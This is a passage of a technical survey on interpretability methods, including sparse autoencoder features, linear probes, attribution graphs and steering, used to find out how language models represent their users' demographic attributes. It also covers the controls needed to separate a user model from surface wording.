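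The features also don't capture everything in the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the released Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B left between 32% and 44% of the variance unexplained on Wikipedia text. A search among the features misses any information in that remainder, which a probe can still use.

### Searching the names

Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B have from about 16,000 to a million features. On the download page (*gemma-scope-2-4b-it*), the developers recommend 64,000 or 256,000 features for general use, with 30 to 60 active per token. At one minute each, reading 256,000 features would take more than two years of full-time work. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue that the main difficulty has shifted from learning features to finding the interesting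 ones.

The quickest way to find features about the user is to have a language model name every feature and then search the names. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small model, and kept the 16 contexts in which each of 36,864 features was most active. They marked the active tokens and had GPT-5 mini complete the sentence "This neuron captures...". A second model turned each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings got similar lists. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing feature dictionaries, has a *Gemma-3-27B* page where anyone can type a word and search the generated names.

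A researcher who searches the feature names for "teenager" has already decided that age matters and that "teenager" is the right category, just as someone building a probe does. The model that names the features is given tokens and their surrounding text, so it tends to describe the text rather than the person who wrote it. One of the SmolLM2 names, for example, covers configuration-file extensions, short abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A feature that tracks anxious users might well be named "questions about symptoms", and a search for "anxious" could miss it. Even a plausible name may not match what the feature does.

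Marcílio-Jr and Eler try to reduce the dependence on queries by mapping the whole dictionary, so a person can start from broad clusters and zoom in. This could reveal a group of features that nobody would have searched for. However, their own examples are mostly groups of punctuation marks and interface symbols. The map also places features by their names, so a feature with a misleading name will be in the wrong place.

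### Ranking features on a contrast set

Another approach ignores the names at first and starts from two groups of texts. To look for features about age, a researcher could collect conversations with teenagers (group $A$) and with adults (group $B$), run both through the model, and compute the strength of every feature at the end of each user message. The score of feature $i$ is the difference between its two averages:

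$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} f_i(x)$$

The researcher sorts the features by the size of this difference and reads the texts on which the top ones are most active.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) did this with 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to find which features make up the direction behind a small chatbot's refusals. In the better of the paper's two dictionaries, the top feature was active at the end of harmful requests, with a difference of 1.55, and another was active at the end of harmless ones, with a difference of −0.79. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranked features for personality traits in a similar way, using positive and negative examples for each trait.

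A contrast set is a labelled dataset, because researchers choose the attribute, divide it into classes and assign each text to a class, as they would for a probe. If the conversations are role-played, their stereotypes also influence which features are selected. Calling those features "unsupervised" because the dictionary was trained without labels would be misleading.

However, the labels here only select among directions that already exist, whereas in a probe they determine thousands of weights. A person can also read the texts that activate each selected feature. If the top "female" feature is active on every mention of a dress, whoever wrote it, the reader may notice. A probe's weights would not reveal this.

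A dictionary contains so many features that some will seem related to the user by chance. Out of 65,000 features, about 3,250 would pass a significance test at the 5% level even if none had anything to do with the user. Researchers therefore have to check the selected features on new conversations, preferably from another source. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that show whether a question is answerable and found that they carried over inconsistently to other datasets.

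It might be enough to label which texts share an author. The essay *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes collecting texts by the same author on different topics and keeping only the features that stay active in all of them. These should reflect the author rather than the topic, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether age or profession matters. The essay doesn't test this method. The remaining features would probably reflect punctuation habits as well as anything the model infers about the person, and someone would still have to tell the two apart.

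### Comparing activity before and after chat training

Developers first train a language model to continue ordinary text, which produces the *base* model, and then train it further to answer as an assistant. If this second stage teaches the model to keep track of a user, the features that change during it are natural candidates for a user model. To find them, researchers run the same conversations through both versions, compare how often and how strongly each feature is active, and examine the features that changed most.

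The comparison needs features that correspond across the two versions. Training a separate dictionary for each version is a poor way to get them, because Ghosh and colleagues found that most features had no close match even when both dictionaries were trained on the same language model. Many apparently "new" features could therefore come from dictionary training alone. One solution is to apply a single dictionary to both versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained its dictionary on the base version of GPT-4o and then used it on chats with later versions. McDougall and colleagues instead start from the base model's dictionary and train it a little further on the chat model, so most features should keep their position in the dictionary and their meaning.

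This doesn't require anyone to label users. It assumes that features about the user are among those that chat training changes, which could easily be wrong. Base models already learn to recognise authors from their writing, and a feature for teenage authors might serve for teenage users without changing. Chat training also affects politeness, formatting and refusals, so features for these would appear in the same list. The choice of conversations matters too, because a feature for medical professionals can't show a change if no medical professional appears in them. The result is a shorter list of unnamed features, and the researcher has to return to the names or to a contrast set to interpret it.

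### Tracing an answer back to its features

The remaining approach traces backwards from the model's answer to the features that influenced it. Within a layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The MLP makes tracing difficult because its output is not a simple sum of the effects of its inputs. Researchers therefore often replace the sparse autoencoder with a *transcoder*, a similar network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features.

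If researchers also hold the attention pattern fixed, a feature with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ directly contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e)$ to a later feature that reads the direction $e$. For example, a strength of 2 and an overlap $d_i \cdot e$ of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. Software can compute these contributions for every pair of active features on one prompt, discard the small ones and draw the rest as a network called an *attribution graph*. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders for this kind of tracing and ordinary residual-stream dictionaries for finding features connected to a behavioural trait.

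The researcher chooses which output the graph will explain, and that choice depends on a hypothesis. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* began with a direction already known to control refusals in a Gemma 2 model, then looked for the features that feed into it. To trace how a model represents its user, a researcher must first suspect that a particular answer depends on who is asking. The researcher must also interpret the features in the graph, usually with the help of their generated names.

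### Gender features in Gemma 2 2B

*Micro-experiment*, a forum post about how Gemma 2 2B represents gender, gives a small example of such a trace. It used Neuronpedia to build attribution graphs for two unfinished sentences, "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". The model's most likely continuations were words like "man", "boy" and "lad" for John, and "woman", "girl" and "lady" for Mary. The post then picked out the features related to gender from those with the largest contributions. Others concerned youth or people in general.

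Gender features accounted for 73.8% of the contribution to "woman" but only 28.8% of the contribution to "man". These shares count only features that contributed at least 1.0, and they exclude whatever the features failed to reconstruct. Steering also suggested that "woman" depended more on gender features than "man" did. Steering the female features by a factor of −0.1 was enough to turn "woman" into "man", but steering the male features by −0.5 or even −1.0 did not produce a female noun. Strengthening the male features by 0.5 changed the model's description of John to "a young, energetic cat".

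The post tentatively concludes that the model treats people as male by default unless female features are active. The steering results support this better than the percentages do, because the percentages depend on which features one person counted as related to gender. Two sentences are also very little evidence for a general default. The researcher also tried other languages and got mostly male nouns in German and French and female ones in Spanish, but commenters pointed out that the beginnings of the sentences already indicated the gender. In German, for example, "ein junger" can only continue with a masculine noun. In Choi and colleagues' story test, the Llama models defaulted to female characters, so a male default doesn't hold everywhere.

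The experiment concerns nouns in the output more than the user. John and Mary are characters in a sentence, and their names already indicate their gender, so the model has nothing to infer about the person typing. Most of the gender features were in the last four to six of the model's 26 layers, close to the output, and they may do little more than help select "man" or "woman" as the next word. A trace would reach the user model only if the output depended on the user, as the Portuguese endings did in Viégas and Wattenberg's example, and the conversation hinted at the user's gender without stating it.

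### The training text limits what there is to find

All four approaches select from the features a dictionary already has, which depend on its training text. Kissane and colleagues tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chatbot. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features with identical settings, each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

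On chat conversations, the dictionary trained on chats explained slightly more of the variance, the usual measure, than the one trained on the Pile (81% versus 75%). The difference was much larger for the direction behind refusals. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to reconstruct that direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. One of the top three Pile features for the contrast between harmful and harmless requests was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry.

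Kissane and colleagues suspect that the cause is frequency. Harmful text is common on the web, but instructions to do something harmful are rare, so using one of 32,768 features to represent them does little to lower the loss. They also trained dictionaries on the base model, and one trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's dictionary trained on web text, so the training text mattered more than the version of the model.

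The experiment used one small model, one older type of autoencoder and one training run for each dictionary. It did not cover user attributes, but the same reasoning should apply to them. Web pages have authors and readers but rarely contain someone asking an assistant for help, so a dictionary trained on them may have a feature for "text by a teenager" but none for "the person I am answering is a teenager". Current open dictionaries differ widely in this respect.

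| Source | Model under study | Training of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, base and chat | Pretraining text, then chats for the chat versions |

The original Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released for Gemma 2 in *Gemma Scope* (2024), were also mainly for base models and covered the chat version at only one size. For the newer chat dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets and had Gemma 3 write the replies. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise provides dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. The dictionaries in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) were trained on a mixture of about 35% chat, 64% general text and 1% examples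 of misaligned behaviour, which the researchers added deliberately.

Adding such examples raises the chance that the dictionary will have features for them. Similarly, someone who wants features about users who are children could add conversations with children to the training text. The training would still use no labels, but the choice of text would influence which features the dictionary has.

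## Does the readout follow the person or the wording?

A probe that outputs "female" for a conversation about clothes may be reading the model's estimate of the user's gender, or it may only be detecting the mention of clothes. In the second case it relies on a *spurious correlate*, a cue that correlates with the attribute in the training conversations whether or not the model uses it as evidence about the person. Such cues allowed Garg to match TalkTuner's published probes with a linear classifier whose only inputs were weighted counts of words, word pairs and strings of two to four letters. He trained it on most of the conversations and tested it on a held-out fifth.

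| Attribute | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor when trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the interval of its word-counting floor, and every control probe falls below the floor. The control probes' shortfall is clear for age and education but within the margin of error for gender and socioeconomic status. Their result is more of a problem for TalkTuner, because they read the state that leads to the model's ordinary reply. The word counter does about as well (0.91 to 0.98) when given only the user's messages, so the cues are in what GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote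 while playing the user.

A classifier that had learned how women write should do equally well whichever model plays the woman. When the word counter is trained on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its score drops to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that it relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the text. His results support this for age and socioeconomic status but hardly for gender. A word counter trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's users scores 0.93 for age, 0.97 for socioeconomic status and 0.77 for gender. Training on GPT-3.5's users instead lowers the score by five to seven points for age and socioeconomic status, but by one point for gender. Llama-2-Chat's men and women seem to be harder to tell apart by their words in the first place.

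### Little room above the floor

Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the *headroom*. For these conversations he sets the ceiling to 1, because nobody knows how well a perfect reader could do. With $p$ for the probe's accuracy and $f$ for the floor, his normalised score becomes

$$U = \frac{p - f}{1 - f} = 1 - \frac{1 - p}{1 - f}$$

For the gender reading probe, this gives $(0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92) = 0.25$. Garg reports 0.27, which he computed from unrounded values. The probe seems to recover about a quarter of what can't be predicted from the wording.

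This number means little because, as the second form of the equation shows, it is one minus the ratio of two small error rates, here 6% for the probe and 8% for the word counter. The test set for each attribute has roughly 600 to 900 conversations, so the word counter's 8% amounts to a few dozen mistakes. If the true floor is 0.89, the lower end of its interval, $U$ is 0.45, and if it is 0.94, $U$ is zero. The ceiling matters as much. If one conversation in 25 gave no hint of the user's gender, a reader would have to guess on those, so the ceiling would be about 0.98 and $U$ would rise to 0.33. Small error rates also explain the −1.17 that Garg gets for the education control probe, where the probe's error rate is 7% and the word counter's is 3%.

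A lower floor would make $U$ much steadier. If a gender probe scored 0.94 on the test across generators, where the floor is 0.76, $U$ would be 0.75, and it would stay between 0.73 and 0.78 across the floor's whole interval. Unfortunately, Garg gives no probe scores for that test, even though its floor is low enough for them to be informative.

TalkTuner's accuracies therefore cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Garg's results for a network trained on Othello show that a probe can score below the floor even when the network represents the information, if the probe's labels don't match how the network represents it. Garg first trained linear probes to read whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or none. They scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 set by a classifier that was given only who had placed each disc, with none of the later flips. When the discs were relabelled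 as "mine" and "theirs" relative to the player about to move, the linear probes scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81.

The model's only evidence about the user is the text, so its estimate of the user must depend partly on the wording. A probe that relies on wording can therefore still be a good one, provided its reading changes for the same reasons as the model's estimate.

### Steering as a reply

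The most direct reply to Garg is that Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's answers by steering along the probes' directions, which a word counter cannot do. In the follow-up poster, Chen reports that steering on 120 requests to several open chatbots had the same effects on the answers as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. Steering toward higher socioeconomic status in small steps also gradually raised the price of the recommended items.

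This is good evidence that the directions overlap with something the models use, but it doesn't validate the reading. Suppose a probe's direction $v$ is the sum of two perpendicular parts, $u$, which affects the model's answers, and $w$, which only tracks whether the conversation mentions clothes. Steering along $v$ always adds some of $u$, so the answers change. The reading, however, is

$$v \cdot x = u \cdot x + w \cdot x$$

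and a mention of a dress can raise it through $w$ alone. A direction can thus pass every steering test and still give a false reading for a man who sews.

The poster also has a result that answers Garg more directly. The gender probes, trained only on role-played conversations, correctly identified the self-reported gender of 89.5% of real people from their Reddit comments. GPT-3.5's role-playing habits can't explain much of that accuracy. A word counter trained on the same conversations should be tested on the same comments, since women and men on Reddit may differ in topic much as they do in GPT-3.5's role-play. The accuracy also depends on the share of men in the sample, which the poster doesn't give. On real chatbot conversations, the decoder of Choi and colleagues got only 61% of users' genders right, so Reddit comments may reveal more about gender.

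In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for links with behaviour without steering the models. They used linear probes to read models' impressions of a prompt from the activations, and found that these impressions predict the quality of the reply and how much it hedges. The models reported the impressions less consistently when asked. The correlation has another possible explanation, because dialect and style also affected the impressions, and an unfamiliar dialect can make a reply worse directly, as it did with Amazon's Rufus when users left out the word "is".

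### Names, jobs and hobbies

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reduced the problem by training probes on statements such as "I'm a woman" and testing them on cues that the training prompts did not use to mark the attribute. They studied Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the 1B version of OLMo 2. To test first names, they wrote 25 messages, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you", for each of the 50 most common names per gender in US Census records. Given one male and one female name, Magistral's gender probe ranked the two correctly 98.9% of the time. For race, tested with the most common surnames of Black and white Americans, the figure was 98.4%.

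The gender readings for occupations closely followed the share of women in each job in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and also in Magistral, where the rank correlation was 0.79. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested the probes on 59 cultural items, such as skateboards and opera, that 398 Americans had rated on scales of gender, race and class in an earlier survey. They checked whether the probes ordered pairs of items the same way as the respondents, using only pairs that the respondents had clearly distinguished. The GPT-OSS probes matched the survey's order on 80% of pairs for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on class was uneven, at 89% for vehicles but only 53% for music and 51% for clothes.

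Training a word counter on "I'm a woman" gives it no information linking the name Connor to men, so its accuracy here should be close to chance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compute that accuracy, but their design resembles the transfer test in which the published truth probes far outscored Garg's word counter. It provides much better evidence than TalkTuner's accuracies that the activations contain information beyond the wording.

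The activations might add only shallow information, however. Older language technology gave each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words around it, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that these lists already encode associations with gender, race and class. A sum of such lists might rank nurses and plumbers correctly without representing who is speaking. A fairer baseline for this experiment would be the same probe trained on the model's own token vectors before the first layer. Garg also describes *conditional probing*, which gives one classifier both the baseline and the activations and measures how much the activations improve it. This avoids penalising a deep layer for dropping details of the wording that it no longer needs.

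Some of the evidence goes beyond word associations. The probes still worked on messages like one from a pregnant user to whom "a poor Black man" gives up his seat, where adding up the word associations would mix the two people's traits. In steering tests, changing the gender direction shifted the models' guesses about whether the user's name was Luna or Max. When GPT-OSS had only a first name in its stored notes, it recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names. A name can influence a recommendation in many ways, so this last effect may not depend on the direction the probe found.

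### When the statement and the topics disagree

The person and the wording conflict most clearly when a user says one thing about himself and then talks about subjects that suggest another. Neplenbroek and colleagues included such conversations in a set of 14,000. Each user either states an attribute in an introduction or gives none, then discusses six items of food, drink, hobbies or character. The items are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

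When users didn't introduce themselves, the probes reacted strongly to the topics. Gemma 2's race probe gave "Asian" 98.8% of the time after six stereotypically Asian items, against 7.4% after neutral items. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating the attribute made the probes more accurate, but they still sometimes followed the topic. When users who said they were white talked about another group's stereotypical interests, Gemma's probe gave that group more often than white. Llama's errors were mostly about gender, which its probe got wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

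Two other measurements help show whether these errors come from the model or the probe. For the first, *surprisal*, the researchers insert "I think the gender of this user is" and check which group the model gives the highest probability as the next word. This measure also shifted with the stereotypes, and it requires no training, so it can't have learned a shortcut from labels. The second uses the model's answers to indirect questions, such as requests for books about people of the user's background. In Gemma, these answers named the stereotyped gender more often in every combination, by between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points, so both the probe and the answers indicate that the model misjudges the user. Llama's answers showed no consistent increase, so some of the 38.6% may be the probe's own error, or Llama may hold a mistaken estimate that doesn't affect these answers.

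Stories and recommendations are also imperfect evidence of how a model represents its user. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote a story about the user's cultural festival with Korean street food and K-pop. It may have represented the user as Korean, or it may have continued with the subject of the conversation.

### One emoji

*What gives you away*, a forum post from August 2026, tested which details of a message change a probe's readout. Its author retrained TalkTuner-style probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood on Llama-3.2-3B, a small chatbot. The author then wrote 48 neutral messages on subjects such as travel, cooking and money, and edited them to make 520 *minimal pairs*, each containing two messages that differ in only one respect, such as slang, spelling, an emoji or a statement about the user.

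Adding one emoji changed the probe's gender reading from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages and never from female to male. The probe's score shifted by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Relative to random edits, emojis affected the gender reading more than users' statements about themselves did, though many of those statements were probably not about gender. An emoji also changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs and of mood in 50%. The emoji's position mattered little, since an emoji in the middle of the message kept 89% of the effect.

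Other edits had more specific effects. More complex grammar raised the education reading, while typos and missing capitals sometimes lowered it. British spelling and writing out "I'm" as "I am" had almost no effect, which suggests that the readout doesn't respond to every change in surface form. "Five-star" and similar words changed the socioeconomic reading in 6 of 10 pairs, but "cheapest" and similar words did so in only 1 of 16.

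The author retrained the probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and found much the same pattern of sensitivities, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the first model. However, the effect of emojis on the gender readout was less than half as large in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The agreement across the four models is not fully independent evidence, because all the probes were trained the same way. For example, if role-played women used more emojis in the training conversations, all the probes could have learned that association.

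One example in the post links the cue to the model's answer. When a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight, the probe gives 0.88 for male. With an emoji added, it gives 0.90 for female, and the reply focuses more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This experiment would be worth running on all the pairs in which the reading flipped.

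### Is the male default in the probe or in the model?

A neutral question reads as male with a probability of 0.94 in Llama-3.2-3B. "As a dad of three" brings this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" brings it to 0.50. The last figure seems absurd, but it makes more sense as a score before the probe converts it to a probability:

| Message | Score for "male" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.75 | 0.94 |
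| "As a dad of three" | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 0.50 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the score by the same amount, 2.75, in opposite directions. If the neutral message had scored zero, "mum" would have read as 6% male and "dad" as 94%. The probe responds correctly to both words, but the neutral message's nonzero score skews the percentages. Displaying the change from a neutral message would have given the right answer for the mother of three, for whom the raw percentage is useless.

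A commenter suggested that the starting point is a property of the probe. The author replied that the probe was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so it should not favour either. But balanced training only makes the probe roughly unbiased on average over conversations like those it was trained on, in which a role-played user revealed a gender. A single neutral question is a different kind of input, and nothing in the training determines how the probe should score it.

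The author also asked Llama-3.2-3B for the user's gender after one neutral message, and its answer was "male" 78% of the time. In a further test, the probe's output was male 85% of the time. This suggests that the model does have a male default and that the probe slightly exaggerates it. But the model had to choose between "male" and "female", so its answer may not reflect an assumption it would otherwise have made.

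The probes of Neplenbroek and colleagues had a "no information" class, and in neutral conversations they mostly predicted it for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. So a probe's default to one group can come at least partly from having only two options. Age was the exception, as the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" over conversations about things like bread and films. The age probes in the forum project *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* also predicted "child" overwhelmingly often, whatever the user's actual group. It's hard to believe that these models take most adults for children. A commenter on the project suspected that the topic and the sentence used to elicit the reading were affecting the probe's output, and asked for results on a different kind of conversation.

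Researchers could settle the matter for gender without using the probe. They would choose questions that the model answers differently for declared men and declared women, ask them with no declaration, and see which set of answers the neutral ones resemble. If they resemble the answers given to men, the default is in the model, but if they fall in between, the 0.94 is mostly an artefact of the probe. Researchers could also retrain the probe on several unrelated sets of conversations, since a default in the probe should change with the data while one in the model should persist.

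### Whose mood, whose gender?

If a cheerful novelist asks for help with a funeral scene and a mood probe outputs "sad", the probe has detected sadness in the conversation but attributed it to the wrong person. High accuracy can completely hide this failure of binding, because in most training conversations with a sad user, nobody else is sad. *What gives you away* reports that its mood probe only partly distinguishes the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation, and it doesn't treat mood as a user attribute in the same sense as the other four.

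The gender probe may not be much better at separating the user from other people they mention. It rates "My husband and I" as 97% male, slightly more than "my wife and I" at 95%, although most people who mention a husband are women. It does rate "I have a husband" as female. The author found that when a user mentions a sister, a brother or someone with a gendered name, the probe tends to assign that person's gender to the user. The post's probes had no training examples that would have penalised this. The author expects the effect to disappear in larger models, but has not tested that.

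Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did include such examples, about rich neighbours and poor strangers, and their probes performed well on messages about two people, which suggests that training for binding can improve it. But their tests with names, jobs and hobbies all put the cue in the first person. "I work as a nanny" and "my sister works as a nanny" contain the same stereotyped word, so only a readout bound to the user should differ between them. For an attribute such as mood, four versions of a message are enough to test this, pairing a happy or sad user with a happy or sad character in the user's story. The reading should change when the user's mood changes, but not when only the character's does.

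### Do unlabelled features escape?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can't learn to predict "female" from talk about clothes just because GPT-3.5 role-plays women that way. This advantage removes only one source of spurious correlates. The autoencoder still learns from text in which traits and topics are correlated, and a role-played contrast set can bring the stereotypes back.

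Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect the method to favour surface cues. They studied features for reasoning, not features about users, but the argument is general. They write an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The term $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next, spread at random over many other directions. Under an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ on the total strength of the features, the best code shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

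With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the cue has a strength of 1 and comes through at 0.8. The varying part is just as large in total, but each of its components is typically only about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. By the paper's theorem, at most about 5% of the varying part's squared length survives on average, and this bound shrinks rapidly as the number of directions grows. The loss occurs even though the dictionary contains every direction it needs.

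If being a teenager shows in many small ways that differ between conversations, while an emoji looks the same every time, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should favour the emoji. This argument assumes that the trait is also spread out inside the model. The probing results suggest that a model may instead gather its evidence about gender into one consistent direction, and the sparsity penalty would treat that direction and the cue alike. Ma and colleagues call the model behind their argument simplified and use it only to motivate experiments.

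Those experiments used the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. A few of the tokens that most activated each feature were then inserted into text with no reasoning in it. Across these combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This range is generous because it includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, 45 of the 100 features responded, 23 of them strongly.

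In a harder test of the features that passed this one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, wrote texts that contain no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 features tested this way responded specifically to reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to a textbook tone.

This standard is demanding, because a single feature fails if a capable model can find a handful of exceptions in ten attempts. Ma and colleagues leave open that a group of features might track reasoning where no single one does. The gender probe in *What gives you away* would surely fail an equivalent test, given how one emoji affects it, so the result doesn't make probes the safer choice. It does show that a feature chosen by contrast needs the same attempts at refutation as a probe, even though the feature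 was learned without labels.

Another way to avoid attribute labels is to have the model write out its assumption about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this in a case study. The user mentions, for example, lifting heavy weights at the gym, then asks for the summary box of a hypothetical Wikipedia article about themselves. The researchers begin the reply so that the model has to fill in fields such as gender or occupation, then trace the answer back to individual neurons. The model's output replaces the label, and the box is explicitly about the user, which helps with binding. The researchers call the set-up "relatively contrived", since forcing the model to fill in a field may produce an assumption it would never have made in an ordinary reply.

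### Controls for a sound study

A study that claims to read a user model with probes or sparse autoencoder features should rule out the explanations above. No study discussed here has run all of these controls.

| Control | What it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wording floor on the same test data, and a second floor from the model's fixed token vectors | Information that is plain in the text | Garg, word counts only |
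| Training on one source of conversations and testing on another | The style of whoever wrote the training text | Chen, on Reddit comments |
| Messages that reveal nothing about the attribute | A default that looks like an inference | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Minimal pairs, with random edits for comparison | Overreaction to one surface cue | *What gives you away* |
| Topics that contradict what the user has stated | Stereotypes passing for the person | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
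| The same cue attached to someone else | Poor binding | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, stated attributes only |
| Paraphrases and counterexamples written to break the readout | A label that is too broad for what was found | Ma and colleagues |
| Unsteered answers to questions that depend on the attribute | A reading that the model doesn't act on | Choi and colleagues |

Each control also needs more than one kind of cue. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six common ways of conveying the same user attributes to seven models, and criticised earlier work for relying on only one, such as a name. A probe that reads an attribute correctly from names may still fail on dialect or hobbies, and people rarely tell a chatbot their name.

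The most useful combination for a dashboard is contradictory topics with unsteered answers, because the user's true attribute, the wording and the model's assumption can then all differ. In those cases, a readout is correct only if it follows the model's assumption.

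## Which method reads an already named attribute more accurately?

Suppose someone wants to read one attribute, such as whether the user is a child, and has labelled conversations for it. An ordinary probe fits its weights to the raw activation. An *SAE probe* first passes the activation through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), keeps the features that differ most between the two groups, and fits weights only to those:

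$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i(x) + b\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected features. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a raw probe has thousands of weights that can fit chance patterns in the training data, while an SAE probe might have 16. If the features match concepts that the model uses, the smaller probe should lose little useful information and be more reliable on new data. In the largest tests, SAE probes have done worse than raw probes, though two studies favour the features.

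### Four conditions that should favour features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy and whether a sentence is grammatical. Both kinds of probe read the last token in Gemma 2 9B. The features came from released Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,000 to a million features each. For the raw activations, they tried five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

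They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a readout scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1. With so many probes and tasks, some SAE probes will score best on a test set by luck, so for each task the researchers chose the method that did best on separate validation data, as a practitioner who had to choose in advance would. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the two choices on the test data.

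With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This is unsurprising, because there is little reason to restrict a probe to SAE features when clean data is plentiful. The researchers then created four conditions in which the restriction should help.

| Condition | Change to the data | Reason to expect an advantage for features |
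|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | Fewer weights to fit |
| Class imbalance | One class makes up 5% to 95% of the examples | The dictionary may already have a feature for the rare class |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | A few meaningful features can't easily fit random errors |
| Shifted test data | Translations, altered names, harder versions of a task | A feature for the concept should survive a change of wording |

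SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce or imbalanced, when labels were flipped, or when the test data was shifted. With scarce or imbalanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe on as many as 40 tasks, but the average test score did not rise. Because flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, the researchers tested that setting by comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. On the eight tasks with shifted test data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Probe performance differed little across eight kinds of sparse autoencoder published between 2023 and 2024, and the slight trend in favour of newer ones was not statistically significant.

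One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. A "teenage user" feature could fail in the same way for teenagers who write in French. The researchers also removed features that another language model judged irrelevant to the task. On two tasks this raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant features were only a small part of the problem.

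Features did better where the labels were systematically wrong. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, one feature was active on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority much more often than logistic regression did. The sparse autoencoder had learned the feature without seeing the labels, so it had not learned their mistakes. That could be useful for user attributes, where role-played labels contain stereotypes. However, logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, and the two methods were about equally accurate across all sentences.

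### Detecting harmful requests

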